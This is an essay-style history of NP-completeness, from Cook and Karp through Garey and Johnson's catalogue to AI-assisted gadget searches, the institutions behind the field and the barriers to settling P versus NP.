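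Checking a 19-vertex gadget for max-4-cut means going through up to 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) colourings. Nagda and colleagues therefore also had AlphaEvolve make the checking program about 10,000 times faster. Because the faster program might be wrong, they confirmed the final max-k-cut gadgets with a simple brute-force check.

Ni's main new gadget has only four vertices. Like AlphaEvolve's, it builds on a theorem of Johan Håstad about systems of equations x + y + z = t modulo 3, with t equal to 0, 1 or 2. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell systems where nearly all the equations can hold at once from systems where hardly more than a third can. The values 0, 1 and 2 serve as colours. For t = 1 or 2, the gadget joins x, y and z in a triangle of edges with weight 1, and joins a fourth vertex to each of them with an edge of weight 3.

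| Colours of x, y and z | Triangle | Fourth vertex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two equal | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| All equal | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| All different | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The sum x + y + z is 1 or 2 modulo 3 if and only if exactly two of the colours are equal. The gadget can therefore detect a nonzero sum but cannot distinguish 1 from 2. This is enough because swapping 1 and 2 throughout an assignment gives another assignment, and Håstad's limit of about a third applies to that one too.

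For t = 0, Ni doubles the weights of a gadget from Nagda and colleagues, so that it contributes 36 if the equation holds and 32 if not. Håstad's theorem still applies when the three kinds of equation are equally common. If nearly all the equations can hold at once, the average contribution is about (36 + 11 + 11)/3 = 58/3. Otherwise, the assignment and the exchanged assignment each satisfy at most about a third of the equations. The average then starts from (32 + 9 + 9)/3 = 50/3, and each equation adds 2 for each of the two assignments that satisfies it. This raises the average by at most about 4/3, to 54/3. The ratio of 54 to 58 is 27/29.

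A reader can check this proof by hand, although the AI system ran the searches, found the arguments and drafted the paper under Ni's direction. The improvement over AlphaEvolve came from exchanging values rather than using a larger gadget. Ni also proves, with computer checks in exact arithmetic, that if the proof uses Håstad's theorem only as a black box, no gadget of any size can improve on 27/29 for max-3-cut from these equations.

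## Garey and Johnson's catalogue of NP-complete problems

In 1972, anyone who wanted to prove a new problem NP-complete had about twenty known NP-complete problems to start from, most of them in Karp's paper. By 1979, Garey and Johnson's book listed some 300. With the longer list, a researcher was more likely to find a known problem close enough to the new one that the reduction took only a few lines.

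### The naming poll

In October 1973 Donald Knuth wrote to many experts in the field asking for a better term than "polynomial complete". He invited them to vote on "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous". David Johnson, who had just joined Bell Labs, recalls that their reply to Knuth was one of his first collaborations there with Michael Garey. They did not much like any of the three terms and wrote in "NP-complete", as some others did. In January 1974 Knuth gave up his own proposals and declared "NP-complete" the winner. He chose "NP-hard" as the companion term for problems that may lie outside NP.

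Another write-in was "hard-ass", short for "hard as satisfiability", according to the Computational Complexity blog post *By Any Other Name Would Be Just As Hard* (2010). Knuth had wanted "a good term to use for the masses" and thought "NP-hard" usable but slightly too technical. The blogger wishes Knuth had found a more descriptive term, because technical names tend to isolate the field.

The name "NP-complete" could be extended to other classes, as in "PSPACE-complete". It also avoided confusion with "P-complete", which now describes the hardest problems within P, such as linear programming. The contents page in dblp's *SIGACT News (ACM), Volume 6* lists Knuth's announcement directly before an article by Zvi Galil on "p-complete problems", by which Galil meant NP-complete ones. The old terms took years to disappear. A bibliography from Ohio Wesleyan University includes a June 1977 paper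 with "polynomial complete" in its title, so anyone looking for earlier results still had to know several names.

### File cards and unpublished proofs

Shorter lists came before the book. Karp's 1975 journal article listed 25 problems, including some that Garey and Johnson had proved NP-complete. In a paper on simplified NP-complete problems, Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer included an appendix defining the known problems they used. They generally left readers to check that each new problem was in NP and that each translation ran in polynomial time.

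In April 1976, after Johnson gave a talk on approximation guarantees at Carnegie-Mellon University, an editor from Prentice-Hall proposed that he and Garey write a book on approximation algorithms. They decided that readers needed a book on NP-completeness first, and never wrote the one on approximation algorithms. W. H. Freeman published their NP-completeness book, *Computers and Intractability*, in 1979.

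Johnson copied results by hand onto file cards, which he kept in a plastic box. He and Garey could still aim for complete coverage, and their list included most of what others had published by mid-1978. When they noticed an interesting gap, they often proved the missing result themselves and cited it as "Garey and Johnson, unpublished".

Johnson later called this citation unhelpful. A reader can start a new reduction from such a problem knowing only that it is NP-complete, but cannot check or imitate the proof. Johnson kept notes in the same plastic box and wrote in 2012 that most of the proofs could still be reconstructed. Some proofs by other people were also hard to obtain because they were in theses and technical reports. The compiler of the Ohio Wesleyan bibliography could find only a draft of one 1977 conference paper, with pages missing from the middle.

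### Restriction, local replacement and component design

The book sorts proofs of NP-completeness into three kinds, which lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College (2001) rank as easy, medium and hard.

Restriction, the easy kind of proof, shows that the new problem contains a known NP-complete problem as a special case. Johnson's proof for bin packing uses the case where two bins each hold 1 and the numbers add up to 2, which is a form of subset sum. For example, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 fit, because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, but 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 do not. A fast algorithm for bin packing would handle every such instance, so it would also solve subset sum.

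The special case has to be hard. Bin packing also contains the case where every number is 1/2, but that case is trivial, so it doesn't show that bin packing is hard. Skiena's *The NP-Completeness Challenge* gives another example of restriction: finding a path of a given length in a graph includes finding one that visits every vertex.

Local replacement changes each part of an instance separately, by the same rule. Skiena's example is the reduction from SAT to 3SAT, which splits long clauses. The splitting doesn't depend on the rest of the formula, so an argument about one clause covers all of them. The reduction from directed to undirected Hamiltonian circuit similarly replaces each vertex with three.

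Component design builds the new instance from gadgets with different functions. One example in the book reduces vertex cover directly to the undirected Hamiltonian circuit problem. Given a graph and a number k, the construction is as follows:

1. For each edge, between vertices u and v, make a component with two rows of six vertices, one row for u and one for v. Each row is a path. Four more edges connect the third vertex of each row to the first vertex of the other, and the sixth vertex of each row to the fourth of the other.
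2. For each original vertex, link all its rows end to end in a chain.
3. Add k selector vertices, with edges from each selector to both ends of every chain.

Each component has 12 vertices and 14 edges, and a round trip can enter or leave it only at the ends of its rows. There are two ways to visit all 12 vertices. The trip can run along the two rows on separate passes. Or it can enter on u's row, cross to the start of v's row after three vertices, run the whole length of that row, and cross back to finish u's. (The same works with u and v exchanged.)

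The trip follows one original vertex's chain between each selector and the next, so the k selectors pick out k vertices. The trip reaches every component exactly when these k vertices include at least one end of every edge. If the original graph has four vertices and four edges and k = 2, the new graph has 4 × 12 + 2 = 50 vertices. Ohio Wesleyan University's *Hamiltonian Path*, a page from a teaching blog about the book, rates the reduction 9 out of 10 for difficulty.

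Once someone has proved a problem NP-complete, others can cite the result instead of repeating the work. For example, one can prove by restriction that finding long paths is hard, because the Hamiltonian path problem is the special case in which the path must visit every vertex. A longer catalogue makes such shortcuts more common.

### Looking up a scheduling problem

Suppose a laboratory has several identical machines that each need an hour of cleaning after every job. A researcher wants to know whether all the jobs and cleaning can finish by a deadline, and suspects the problem is NP-complete.

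The book arranges its list by subject. Multiprocessor scheduling is entry SS8, under sequencing and scheduling, and the University of Liverpool's *Annotated List of Selected NP-complete Problems* includes it under the same code. The problem is to decide whether a given number of identical processors can finish a set of tasks with whole-number running times by a deadline. The entry lists partition as the starting problem, and the proof is by restriction. With two processors and a deadline of half the total running time, the tasks fit only if they divide into two groups with equal sums.

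If the laboratory problem allowed a cleaning time of zero, it would contain SS8, and the proof would be finished. Since cleaning always takes an hour, the researcher has to adapt the proof. Each number a in the partition problem becomes a job of 2a − 1 hours, or 2a hours with cleaning. Doubling ensures that no job has length zero. There are two machines, and the deadline is the sum of the original numbers.

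For example, the numbers 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 add up to 10. They become jobs of 5, 3, 3, 3 and 1 hours, or 6, 4, 4, 4 and 2 hours including cleaning. One machine can do the jobs that take 6 and 4 hours and the other can do the rest, so both finish at hour 10. The numbers 3, 3, 3 and 1 also add up to 10 but have no equal split, so their jobs cannot meet the deadline. Since an assignment of jobs to machines is a certificate, the laboratory problem is NP-complete.

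Adding an hour to each job turns the laboratory problem back into SS8, so the entry's comments on easier cases also apply to it. If all jobs have the same length, the problem is easy. If the number of machines is fixed and the running times are small, a table method like the one for knapsack solves it.

### The twelve open problems

The book ends its list with twelve problems that nobody had proved NP-complete or solved in polynomial time. In 2012 Johnson counted five in P, five NP-complete and two still open.

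| Problem | Question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Can a set of linear inequalities hold together? | P |
| Composite number | Does a number have a divisor other than 1 and itself? | P |
| Total unimodularity | Does every square submatrix have determinant 0, 1 or −1? | P |
| Spanning tree parity | With edges in pairs, can a tree reach every vertex and use both or neither of each pair? | P |
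| Subgraph homeomorphism | Does a graph contain a fixed graph H, with paths in place of its edges? | P |
| Chromatic index | Can k colours colour the edges so that edges that meet differ? | NP-complete |
| Graph genus | Can one draw a graph without crossings on a surface with k handles? | NP-complete |
| Chordal completion | Can k extra edges give every cycle longer than a triangle a shortcut? | NP-complete |
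| Partial order dimension | Can k rankings together determine a partial order? | NP-complete |
| Minimum-length triangulation | Can one triangulate points in the plane with lines of total length at most B? | NP-complete |
| Graph isomorphism | Are two graphs the same apart from the names of their vertices? | Open |
| Three-processor scheduling | Can three machines finish equal-length tasks by a deadline if some must wait for others? | Open |

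Karp's three unclassified problems are all in the table. According to the Liverpool list, chromatic index was proved NP-complete soon after the book went to press, while minimum-length triangulation was not resolved until 2006. The even split among the ten resolved problems suggests that a long failure to find either a reduction or a fast algorithm was only weak evidence that the other existed.

Graph isomorphism was still unclassified in September 2026, according to Senellart and Gnatenko. The scheduling problem also appears to be open. It is in P for two machines and NP-complete when the number of machines is part of the input, so the smallest unresolved case is three machines.

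### The column and the book's sales

Garey and Johnson left the book unchanged apart from a two-page update in later printings. Johnson reported newer results in "The NP-Completeness Column: An Ongoing Guide", which ran in the *Journal of Algorithms* from 1981 to 1992 and resumed in *ACM Transactions on Algorithms* in 2005. He intended the later columns as groundwork for a second edition, but in 2012, four years before his death, he described that edition as "perpetually planned but never started".

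Garey and Johnson had promised their publisher that the book would sell 5,000 copies, which they considered optimistic. By 2012 it had sold over 50,000 and had about 40,000 citations on Google Scholar.

### Catalogues that computers can run or check

No single list could cover the later literature. Senellart and Gnatenko found that 475 of 4,795 theoretical computer science preprints from 2025 report a new hardness or completeness result in the title or abstract. Some online successors cover only part of the subject. A compendium in Stockholm concentrates on optimization problems and how well algorithms can approximate them. Ohio Wesleyan University's *Annotated NP-Complete Problems* explains the problems in the 1979 list one by one for students.

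Pan, An and Liu (2026), in *Problem Reductions at Scale*, describe a catalogue whose reductions are programs. They had AI coding agents write most of it in about three months, drawing partly on Garey and Johnson's list. It contains 190 types of problem and 265 reductions. The largest earlier collection of this kind, maintained by hand, had 18 types. As in Levin's definition, each standard reduction also translates solutions back to the original problem. Chains of reductions lead from 3SAT to 78 of the types, which gives a hardness argument for each. Other chains lead from 129 types to integer programming, for which good solvers exist.

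The choice of chain of reductions matters in practice. One chain from max cut to the input format of certain quantum machines needs a number of variables proportional to n, the number of vertices. Another needs about n⁴ variables, ignoring constants, or roughly 500 million for 150 vertices.

The library's tests translate a small instance, solve it, translate the solution back and compare the result with a direct solution. Four faulty reductions passed because they worked for the one solution the test solver returned, though not for other valid solutions. Other AI agents, acting as new users, caught the errors. Pan and colleagues still leave people to choose the reductions, verify the algorithms, construct good examples and approve the final code.

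A proof assistant can rule out such errors for every instance, but using one takes more work. The four earlier libraries that Senellart and Gnatenko compare with theirs contain a total of only seven completeness theorems. Their library has 73, and adding a problem took a median of 869 lines of code, even with the general theory in place. They also had to replace some textbook reductions. Their method allows only reductions that simple logical formulas can describe, and the usual reduction from subset sum to partition does not seem to qualify because it adds up all the numbers in the instance. They reduced a version of SAT to partition instead.

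### Language models writing reductions

In *The Karp Dataset*, DiCicco, Olsen and colleagues (2025) collected 90 reductions with detailed proofs and tested whether language models could write such proofs. The models were OpenAI's o1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the same Llama model after further training on the collection. A graduate student graded each answer 0 for wrong, 1 for seriously flawed but fixable, and 2 for correct or nearly so.

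| Reduction | o1 | Llama | Llama, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition to bin packing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-colouring to planar 3-colouring | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hamiltonian path to k-spanning tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of eight undergraduate exercises | 1.5 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| Average of eight harder reductions | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

All three models could prove bin packing hard by restriction, but they had more trouble with planar colouring, which needs a gadget for crossings. The averages are rough because each set had only eight reductions and there was only one grader.

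One of o1's flawed answers concerned induced matching, the problem of finding k edges in a graph such that no other edge connects their ends. The model started from independent set, the problem of finding k vertices with no edges between them. It made two copies of each vertex, joined them with an edge, and connected both to both copies of every neighbour.

The construction works, but o1's proof of it fails. To get an independent set back from a matching, o1 took each vertex whose two copies were paired. A matching can also pair a copy of one vertex with a copy of its neighbour, and o1's rule takes no vertex from such a pair. The proof is easy to repair by replacing each such pair with the two copies of either vertex. The four faulty programs similarly mishandled some valid solutions when translating them back.

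The o1 model dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what systems can do in late 2026. In the gadget searches by Nagda and colleagues, an AI system did part of the component design for research-level results. It could not optimize the hardness bound directly, so the researchers told it which properties to improve and then worked out the bound from the gadgets it found.

A model also has to recognise a catalogued problem in an unfamiliar description. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested 12 models on writing programs for NP-complete problems and for closely related problems in P. Removing the textbook phrasing lowered accuracy on both kinds. The models had to solve the problems rather than write reductions, and each had one attempt per problem.

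Pan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without a catalogue of reductions to consult. They asked it to divide 150 employees into two teams to maximize the total score of pairs on different teams, without mentioning that this is max cut. On seven of ten instances, the model working alone matched the best result from any of the four set-ups they tried. With the catalogue and instructions for using it, the model did so on all ten, while generating and processing about twice as much text.

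## Conferences, departments and funding

When Cook presented his theorem in May 1971, American theorists of computing had two annual conferences, a newsletter, a growing number of university departments that might employ them and a government programme that funded their research, and almost all of these had begun within the previous twelve years.

### From switching circuits to the theory of computing

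The older of the two conferences began in Chicago in October 1960 as the Symposium on Switching Circuit Theory and Logical Design, part of a larger electronics meeting. According to Miller's *A Brief History of the IEEE/CS Technical Committee on Mathematical Foundations* (2009), its main subjects were finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory) and the minimization of Boolean functions. Minimization was also the favourite problem of Yablonski's circle in Moscow. Engineers wanted the smallest possible circuit because circuits were expensive. As circuits became cheaper and computations larger, researchers turned to studying how much time and memory computations need.

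This change took years. Most of the opening session in November 1964 was on control logic and feedback networks, and Turing machines came up in the next session, according to the programme in the IEEE Computer Society's *5th Annual Symposium on Switching Circuit Theory and Logical Design* (1964). The organizers renamed the meeting Switching and Automata Theory in 1966. It took its present name, the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), in 1975, according to the conference's own history from IEEE FOCS.

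By the late 1960s, getting a paper accepted at the conference now called FOCS was becoming hard. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing researchers and professionals, made this easier by starting a spring conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). The ACM lists the first as 5–7 May 1969 in Marina del Rey, California. Cook presented his paper at the third, on 3–5 May 1971 in Shaker Heights, Ohio. Miller writes that FOCS and STOC served the same researchers and shared many committee members, so theorists could present new work to much of their field twice a year.

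The ACM's theory group, which sponsored STOC, began as a committee. The first issue of its newsletter, dated April 1969, is called "SICACT News", with a C for "committee". According to SIGACT, the newsletter took its present title, SIGACT News, around 1970, after the ACM made the committee a special interest group. Knuth announced the result of his naming poll in this newsletter.

Europe got a conference of its own in July 1972, when the first International Colloquium on Automata, Languages and Programming (ICALP) met near Paris. New journals included the *Journal of Computer and System Sciences* in 1967, the *SIAM Journal on Computing* in 1972 and *Theoretical Computer Science* in 1975. The journals probably mattered less than the conferences for the early spread of NP-completeness, because they published more slowly. Karp's paper appeared in a conference volume in 1972, and the journal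 article he based on it came out three years later.

### The IBM symposium of March 1972

Karp presented his 21 problems at a symposium at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights. The US Office of Naval Research, IBM World Trade Corporation and IBM's mathematics department sponsored it, according to a library record for the proceedings, *Complexity of Computer Computations*. The symposium had 225 registrants, about as many as STOC and FOCS had in 2005, according to a blog post also titled *Complexity of Computer Computations*.

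Karp's paper was not typical of the meeting. The first five papers in *Complexity of Computer Computations* are on arithmetic, covering rational functions, linear equations, polynomials, matrix multiplication and algebraic numbers. Of the four kinds of work described in the preface, Karp's paper fits only one, comparing classes of problems by difficulty. The other three are finding the minimum number of operations for a task, improving algorithms, and computing in parallel.

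The proceedings also contain a transcript of a panel discussion, and the blog post includes edited extracts. Ray Miller, who moderated, asked how the theory was developing from scattered results into something more unified. "Slowly," said Robert Floyd. John Hopcroft thought "it's not" would be more accurate, and doubted that anyone would soon prove Karp's problems hard. Charles Fiduccia blamed a failure to specify the model of computation. Albert Meyer disagreed, saying they had many models but could not prove lower bounds for any of them. Michael Paterson worried about P versus NP itself, saying it would turn out to have been the wrong problem if someone settled it with an ordinary argument that everybody had happened to miss.

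The panelists could not agree on a name for the subject either. Karp thought "computational complexity" was too broad, because it also covered the abstract work of Blum and others, and that "concrete computational complexity" sounded too much like civil engineering. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov had already taken "theory of algorithms". Reviewing the proceedings in *B74-1 Complexity of Computer Computations*, Rice (1974) noted that the panel had not agreed very well on the content of the field, let alone its name, though he thought the book itself defined the field admirably.

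These were some of the best people in the subject (Floyd, Hopcroft, Karp and Rabin, all on the panel, later won the Turing Award), but they had no common name for it and didn't agree on what it included or what was holding it back. People used Karp's reductions anyway, much as chemists who disagreed about atoms used Dalton's laws of chemical proportion. The boundaries of the field settled later. According to the blog post, Blum and his colleagues did join the algorithms researchers, but most of the numerical researchers never really did.

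### Departments and doctorates

When Karp began graduate work at Harvard in 1955, there were no computer science departments anywhere, and nobody had yet coined the term "computer science", according to the Simons Foundation's *Richard Karp*. He took his doctorate at Harvard's Computation Laboratory in 1959. He told Papadimitriou that an academic job was out of the question because his interests did not fit a mathematics department.

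IBM hired Karp and left him free to do his own research about 90 per cent of the time. In 1960 his boss there arranged a series of meetings over several weeks with Dantzig, Fulkerson and other leading figures in optimization. Karp called his nine years at IBM a continuation of his education. He also taught courses at universities in New York City, as a kind of hobby.

In 1968 Michael Harrison, who had published a paper on finite automata at the 1964 switching symposium, telephoned Karp to recruit him for a new computer science department at Berkeley. (The Simons Foundation dates the move to 1969, but Karp and Johnson both give 1968.) The department had split off from electrical engineering, which kept a computer science section with 12 to 15 faculty members. The new department was supposed to lean towards the social sciences and humanities, but Karp found the differences superficial. Many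 people on both sides were bitter. The university eventually merged the new department back into electrical engineering as a division, and in 1973 it made Karp chairman, mainly to help people get past their grudges. Karp wrote his 1972 paper while the two groups were still rivals.

Cook had been at Berkeley too, but in the mathematics department. Johnson reports that Cook spent four years there as an assistant professor and that the department "foolishly denied him tenure". By 1971 Cook was in the computer science department at Toronto. Hartmanis had left General Electric to found Cornell's computer science department, and some of the proofs in Karp's paper came from a seminar there.

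The National Science Foundation's *Computer sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient* gives the figures for the United States as a whole:

| Academic year ending | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 89 | 238 | 19 |
| 1971 | 2,388 | 1,588 | 128 |
| 1976 | 5,664 | 2,603 | 244 |
| 1979 | 8,769 | 3,055 | 210 |

The number of doctorates rose almost sevenfold in the five years before Cook's paper and by about two thirds in the eight years after it. The number of degree programmes doubled between 1966–67 and 1969–70, according to the Southern Regional Education Board's *Production and Utilization of Computer Manpower in U. S. Higher Education*. The report also found that only half the faculty in departments with such programmes had doctorates. By 1975–76 the survey *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science* could collect data from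 60 departments that produced doctorates.

These numbers cover all of computer science, and theory was only a part of it. They are also inexact. A comparison by the National Academies lists four counts of doctorates for each year of the 1980s, and the counts for 1985 range from 248 to 326.

### Who paid

Most of the public money for theory came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research. Karp's 1972 paper acknowledges NSF grant GJ-474. At first the NSF paid for such work through its mathematics division. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates a separate programme for theoretical computer science to 1970.

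The NSF supported theory partly to make computer science respectable. Thomas Keenan, an NSF official, recalled that the field had got its title "without much science in it". The agency decided that a science needed theory, and it encouraged applicants to include some theoretical background in every proposal. Theory was also cheap, which suited an agency used to funding one investigator at a time.

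Theoretical computer science received little funding. In 1973 the NSF spent less than $2 million on it, which was 20 per cent of the agency's budget for computing research. By 1980 the NSF had supported nearly 400 projects in the theory of computation. Agencies with practical missions, such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, tended not to pay for theory directly, though the Office of Naval Research helped sponsor the Yorktown Heights symposium.

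Companies paid for much of the rest. General Electric employed Hartmanis and Stearns when they worked on time limits, IBM employed Cobham and the young Karp, and Bell Labs employed Garey and Johnson. Some of their reasons were commercial. Karp recalled that his work with Miller on parallel computation came partly from IBM's wish to hold patents on algorithms in case they became a competitive issue. The National Research Council says that industrial laboratories let their researchers write books to gain prestige and attract recruits. It does not name the books, but Garey and Johnson's would fit.

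### How students entered

Within months, Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer were teaching Cook's theorem in their autumn 1971 algorithms course at MIT, where Johnson was a graduate student. Around February 1972 Meyer suggested that Johnson work on bin packing, telling him, "You don't need to know anything – you just have to be clever." Meyer had come across the problem in a preprint by Garey, Ronald Graham and Jeffrey Ullman for that spring's STOC.

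Johnson had proved bin packing NP-complete before the IBM symposium in March, the first conference he ever attended. He then wrote a thesis on algorithms that pack the bins nearly as well as possible. Because of this research, Graham and Garey recruited him to Bell Labs, which he joined in 1973 after receiving his doctorate. The work that led to his partnership with Garey on the 1979 catalogue had begun with a preprint, a course and an adviser who knew of a suitable problem.

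Meyer's remark is an exaggeration, but proving a problem NP-complete did require much less preparation than most mathematical research. Papadimitriou, who started graduate school a few months after Karp's paper came out, told Karp that he "never had trouble really choosing a thesis topic". There were plenty of unclassified problems, and a student could usually expect to get an answer.

The field also benefited because newcomers could talk to its leading researchers. Avi Wigderson, who met Karp at a conference in 1980, early in his graduate studies, told the Simons Foundation that it was still easy for a first-year student to approach such people, and gave Karp much of the credit.

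### What the growth figures count

The usual figures for the growth of NP-completeness do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3 | Cook's problems, in modern terms: SAT, 3SAT and the subgraph problem |
| 1972 | 21 | Karp's list, including SAT |
| 1975 | 25 | The list in Karp's journal article |
| Mid-1978 | About 300 | Problems in the first draft of Garey and Johnson's catalogue |
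| 1990s | About 6,000 a year | Papers with "NP-complete" in the title, abstract or keywords |

Only the 1978 figure is close to a complete count. Karp selected his 25 problems for one article, so the jump from 25 to 300 in three years makes the growth look more sudden than it was.

The last figure counts papers that mention NP-completeness, whether or not they prove anything about it. Papadimitriou reported it in *NP-completeness*, a retrospective he presented at ICALP in 1997, after a keyword search of the University of California's online library. He found more papers for "NP-complete" than for "compiler" or "operating system", and the "NP-complete" papers came from fields as distant as statistics and nuclear engineering. In a later search limited to physics and chemistry, he found over 2,000 papers. When he told Karp about these in 2012, Karp wondered how many of the authors knew the term's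 definition and how many just used it to mean "hard".

The Simons Foundation quotes a later estimate by Papadimitriou that a paper with "NP-complete" in its title appears about once an hour. That would be about 8,760 a year from titles alone, compared with 6,000 in the 1990s from titles, abstracts and keywords together. Use of the term may have grown that much, but the estimate sounds more like a figure of speech. For new results, Senellart and Gnatenko's count of preprints from 2025 is a better guide, though it covers only theoretical computer science.

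### How much the institutions explain

Conferences and departments are much of the reason Cook's theorem spread so quickly. Ten months passed between Cook's talk in Ohio and Karp's in Yorktown Heights, and by then an MIT course had already covered the theorem. In 1961 it would have had one young conference, mostly about circuits, and hardly any departments with students to work on it. Levin had no comparable network.

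Conferences, departments and funding do much less to explain why this particular result spread. FOCS, STOC, the newsletter, the NSF programme and the steepest growth in doctorates all came before Cook's paper, and they were equally available to every other theorist. According to Rice, the proceedings of the IBM symposium contain 14 papers. The other 13 had the same audience, sponsors and publisher as Karp's, so none of these advantages can explain why his stood out.

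The timing of later growth supports the same conclusion. Fewer doctorates in computer science were awarded in 1979 than in 1976, yet people went on classifying problems. The NSF's spending on theory rose by only 13 per cent between 1973 and 1996, from $6.1 million to $6.9 million in 1996 dollars. The National Research Council credits Garey and Johnson's book with unleashing a "torrent" of NP-complete problems. The book surely helped, but the torrent had already started, since the book listed about 300 such problems when it came out.

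The result caused some of the institutional growth. Bell Labs hired Johnson for work that had grown out of it, and Papadimitriou, whose career began with it, became a professor at Berkeley.

Papadimitriou attributes the spread of NP-completeness mostly to the theory itself. Polynomial time was an appealing stand-in for "practically solvable", NP covered most of what people wanted to compute, and few problems resisted classification. He adds that many computer scientists in the 1960s felt that automata theory, their previous great paradigm, had run its course, so they were ready for something else. The FOCS organizers renamed their conference twice, which fits this account. Still, Papadimitriou was explaining a success that he had taken part in, in a paper dedicated to Karp, and he did not compare NP-completeness with ideas that had failed to spread.

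His examples from other fields are stronger evidence, because few physicists or chemists went to STOC or held grants for theoretical computer science. In 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced a revolution in cryptography, they cited Karp's paper as one reason to expect new ways of proving ciphers hard to break. They were wrong, because modern cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, and NP-completeness concerns only the worst case.

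## Why reductions spread faster than lower bounds

Conferences and money cannot explain why NP-completeness spread further than other ideas in the same field. Lower bounds, Blum's axiomatic theory, and a later theory of problems that are hard on average drew much of the same talent. Karp and Hopcroft sat on a 1972 panel with Rabin, whose axioms Blum developed (Miller, Thatcher and Bohlinger, 1972, *Panel Discussion*). Johnson says that Cook's main work since has been on proof complexity, which looks for lower bounds on the length of proofs, and that Levin founded the average-case theory himself.

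### Hopcroft's forecast

The panel kept returning to P versus NP. Most people were beginning to think that the two classes differ, but Hopcroft pointed out that, for all anyone knew, every problem in NP could be solved in linear time. He thought it "reasonably safe" to conjecture that nobody would prove within five years that any of Karp's problems needs more than quadratic time. Johnson noted in 2012 that forty years had passed without such a proof.

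Reductions did extend lower bounds to some natural problems. The hierarchy theorem shows that certain contrived problems need exponential time. As Sipser explains, Meyer and Stockmeyer proved lower bounds for natural problems in 1972 by showing that they are complete for large classes that contain such contrived problems. A fast algorithm for the natural problem would then give one for the contrived problem, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. The same approach fails for NP because nobody has proved that any problem in NP, even a contrived one, is outside P.

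### Three barriers

By 2008, researchers had twice identified a property shared by nearly all the techniques they had tried, then proved that no technique with that property could settle P versus NP. Aaronson and Wigderson described both results in *Algebrization* that year and added a third.

The first barrier, relativization, concerns oracles. Diagonalization has one machine simulate another step by step, which still works if both can consult the same oracle. A proof of P ≠ NP by this method alone would therefore hold for every oracle. *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) showed that whether P equals NP depends on the oracle. If the oracle solves a PSPACE-complete problem, P and NP become equal. A deterministic machine can then solve everything in PSPACE in polynomial time, and guessing adds no power, because a machine with polynomial memory can try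 every guess and compute the oracle's answers itself.

Baker and colleagues built another oracle, a set of strings, to make P and NP differ. The problem is to decide whether the set contains a string of length n. A nondeterministic machine can guess one and confirm it with a single query. A deterministic machine that makes n² queries can check only 100 of the 1,024 strings of length 10. If the machine answers no, they add a string it did not check, and if it answers yes, they add nothing, so it is wrong either way. Repeating this at increasing lengths defeats every polynomial-time machine. Dekhtiar had already shown in 1969 that an oracle can separate P from NP, but the barrier also requires an oracle that makes them equal. Baker and colleagues concluded that work on specific, natural problems had a better chance than general constructions.

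Researchers turned to Boolean circuits. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so finding a problem in NP without such circuits would prove P ≠ NP. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had strong lower bounds for restricted circuits. One showed that small circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. For any such circuit, there is a way to fix most of the inputs that makes its output constant, but parity still depends on every input left free.

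The second barrier, natural proofs, dates from 1993. Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, observed that such arguments rely on a property that the hard function has and easily computed functions lack. Random functions usually have it too, and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table. For example, a program can check whether fixing five of a function's ten inputs ever makes it constant by trying all 8,064 ways of fixing them. The chance that any of these makes a random function constant is less than one in 250,000.

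A proof probably cannot establish lower bounds for general circuits by using a property that is reasonably fast to test, common among random functions, and absent from all functions with small circuits. Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, whose truth tables no reasonably fast test can tell from random ones. Testing for the property would tell them apart, so a successful proof would yield fast algorithms for some of the problems that researchers hoped to prove hard. Diagonalization avoids this barrier because it relies on one function's ability to simulate a whole class of machines.

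In the early 1990s a technique called arithmetization got past the first barrier. It turns a formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, x + y − xy equals −1 at x = 2 and y = 3. These extra values help check claims about the formula, because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points, so a random point is likely to expose a false claim. Together with diagonalization, arithmetization gave lower bounds that avoid both earlier barriers, though only for classes larger than NP. Aaronson and Wigderson asked whether the combination could also settle P versus NP. They studied oracles that can evaluate such polynomials as well as true-or-false functions. The main results obtained by arithmetization still hold with these oracles, but P equals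 NP with some of them and not with others. A proof that settles P versus NP therefore needs some further technique. This third barrier is called algebrization.

### P versus NP in 2026

P versus NP is still open, whether or not the 3SAT algorithms of October 2026 are correct. Progress on general circuits has been very slow. Sipser reported in 1992 that the best lower bound for a problem in NP was about 3n gates for n inputs, proved in 1984. Tell (2025), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, gives about 3.1n, proved in 2022, for circuits that may use any gate with two inputs. For 1,000 inputs, the bound rose from about 3,000 gates to 3,100 in 38 years, and a proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would need a bound that exceeds every polynomial. Nobody can even rule out that polynomial-size circuits exist for every problem a machine could solve in exponential time if it got immediate answers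 to questions in NP.

Tell thinks the natural proofs barrier caused "undue demoralization". The theorem is about properties of functions, and "natural proof" has no exact definition. Some lower-bound proofs already avoided the barrier when it appeared. Discouragement may have slowed later work, but it cannot explain why reductions were already spreading much faster than lower bounds in the first two decades, before anyone knew of the barrier.

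### Blum's theory and average-case completeness

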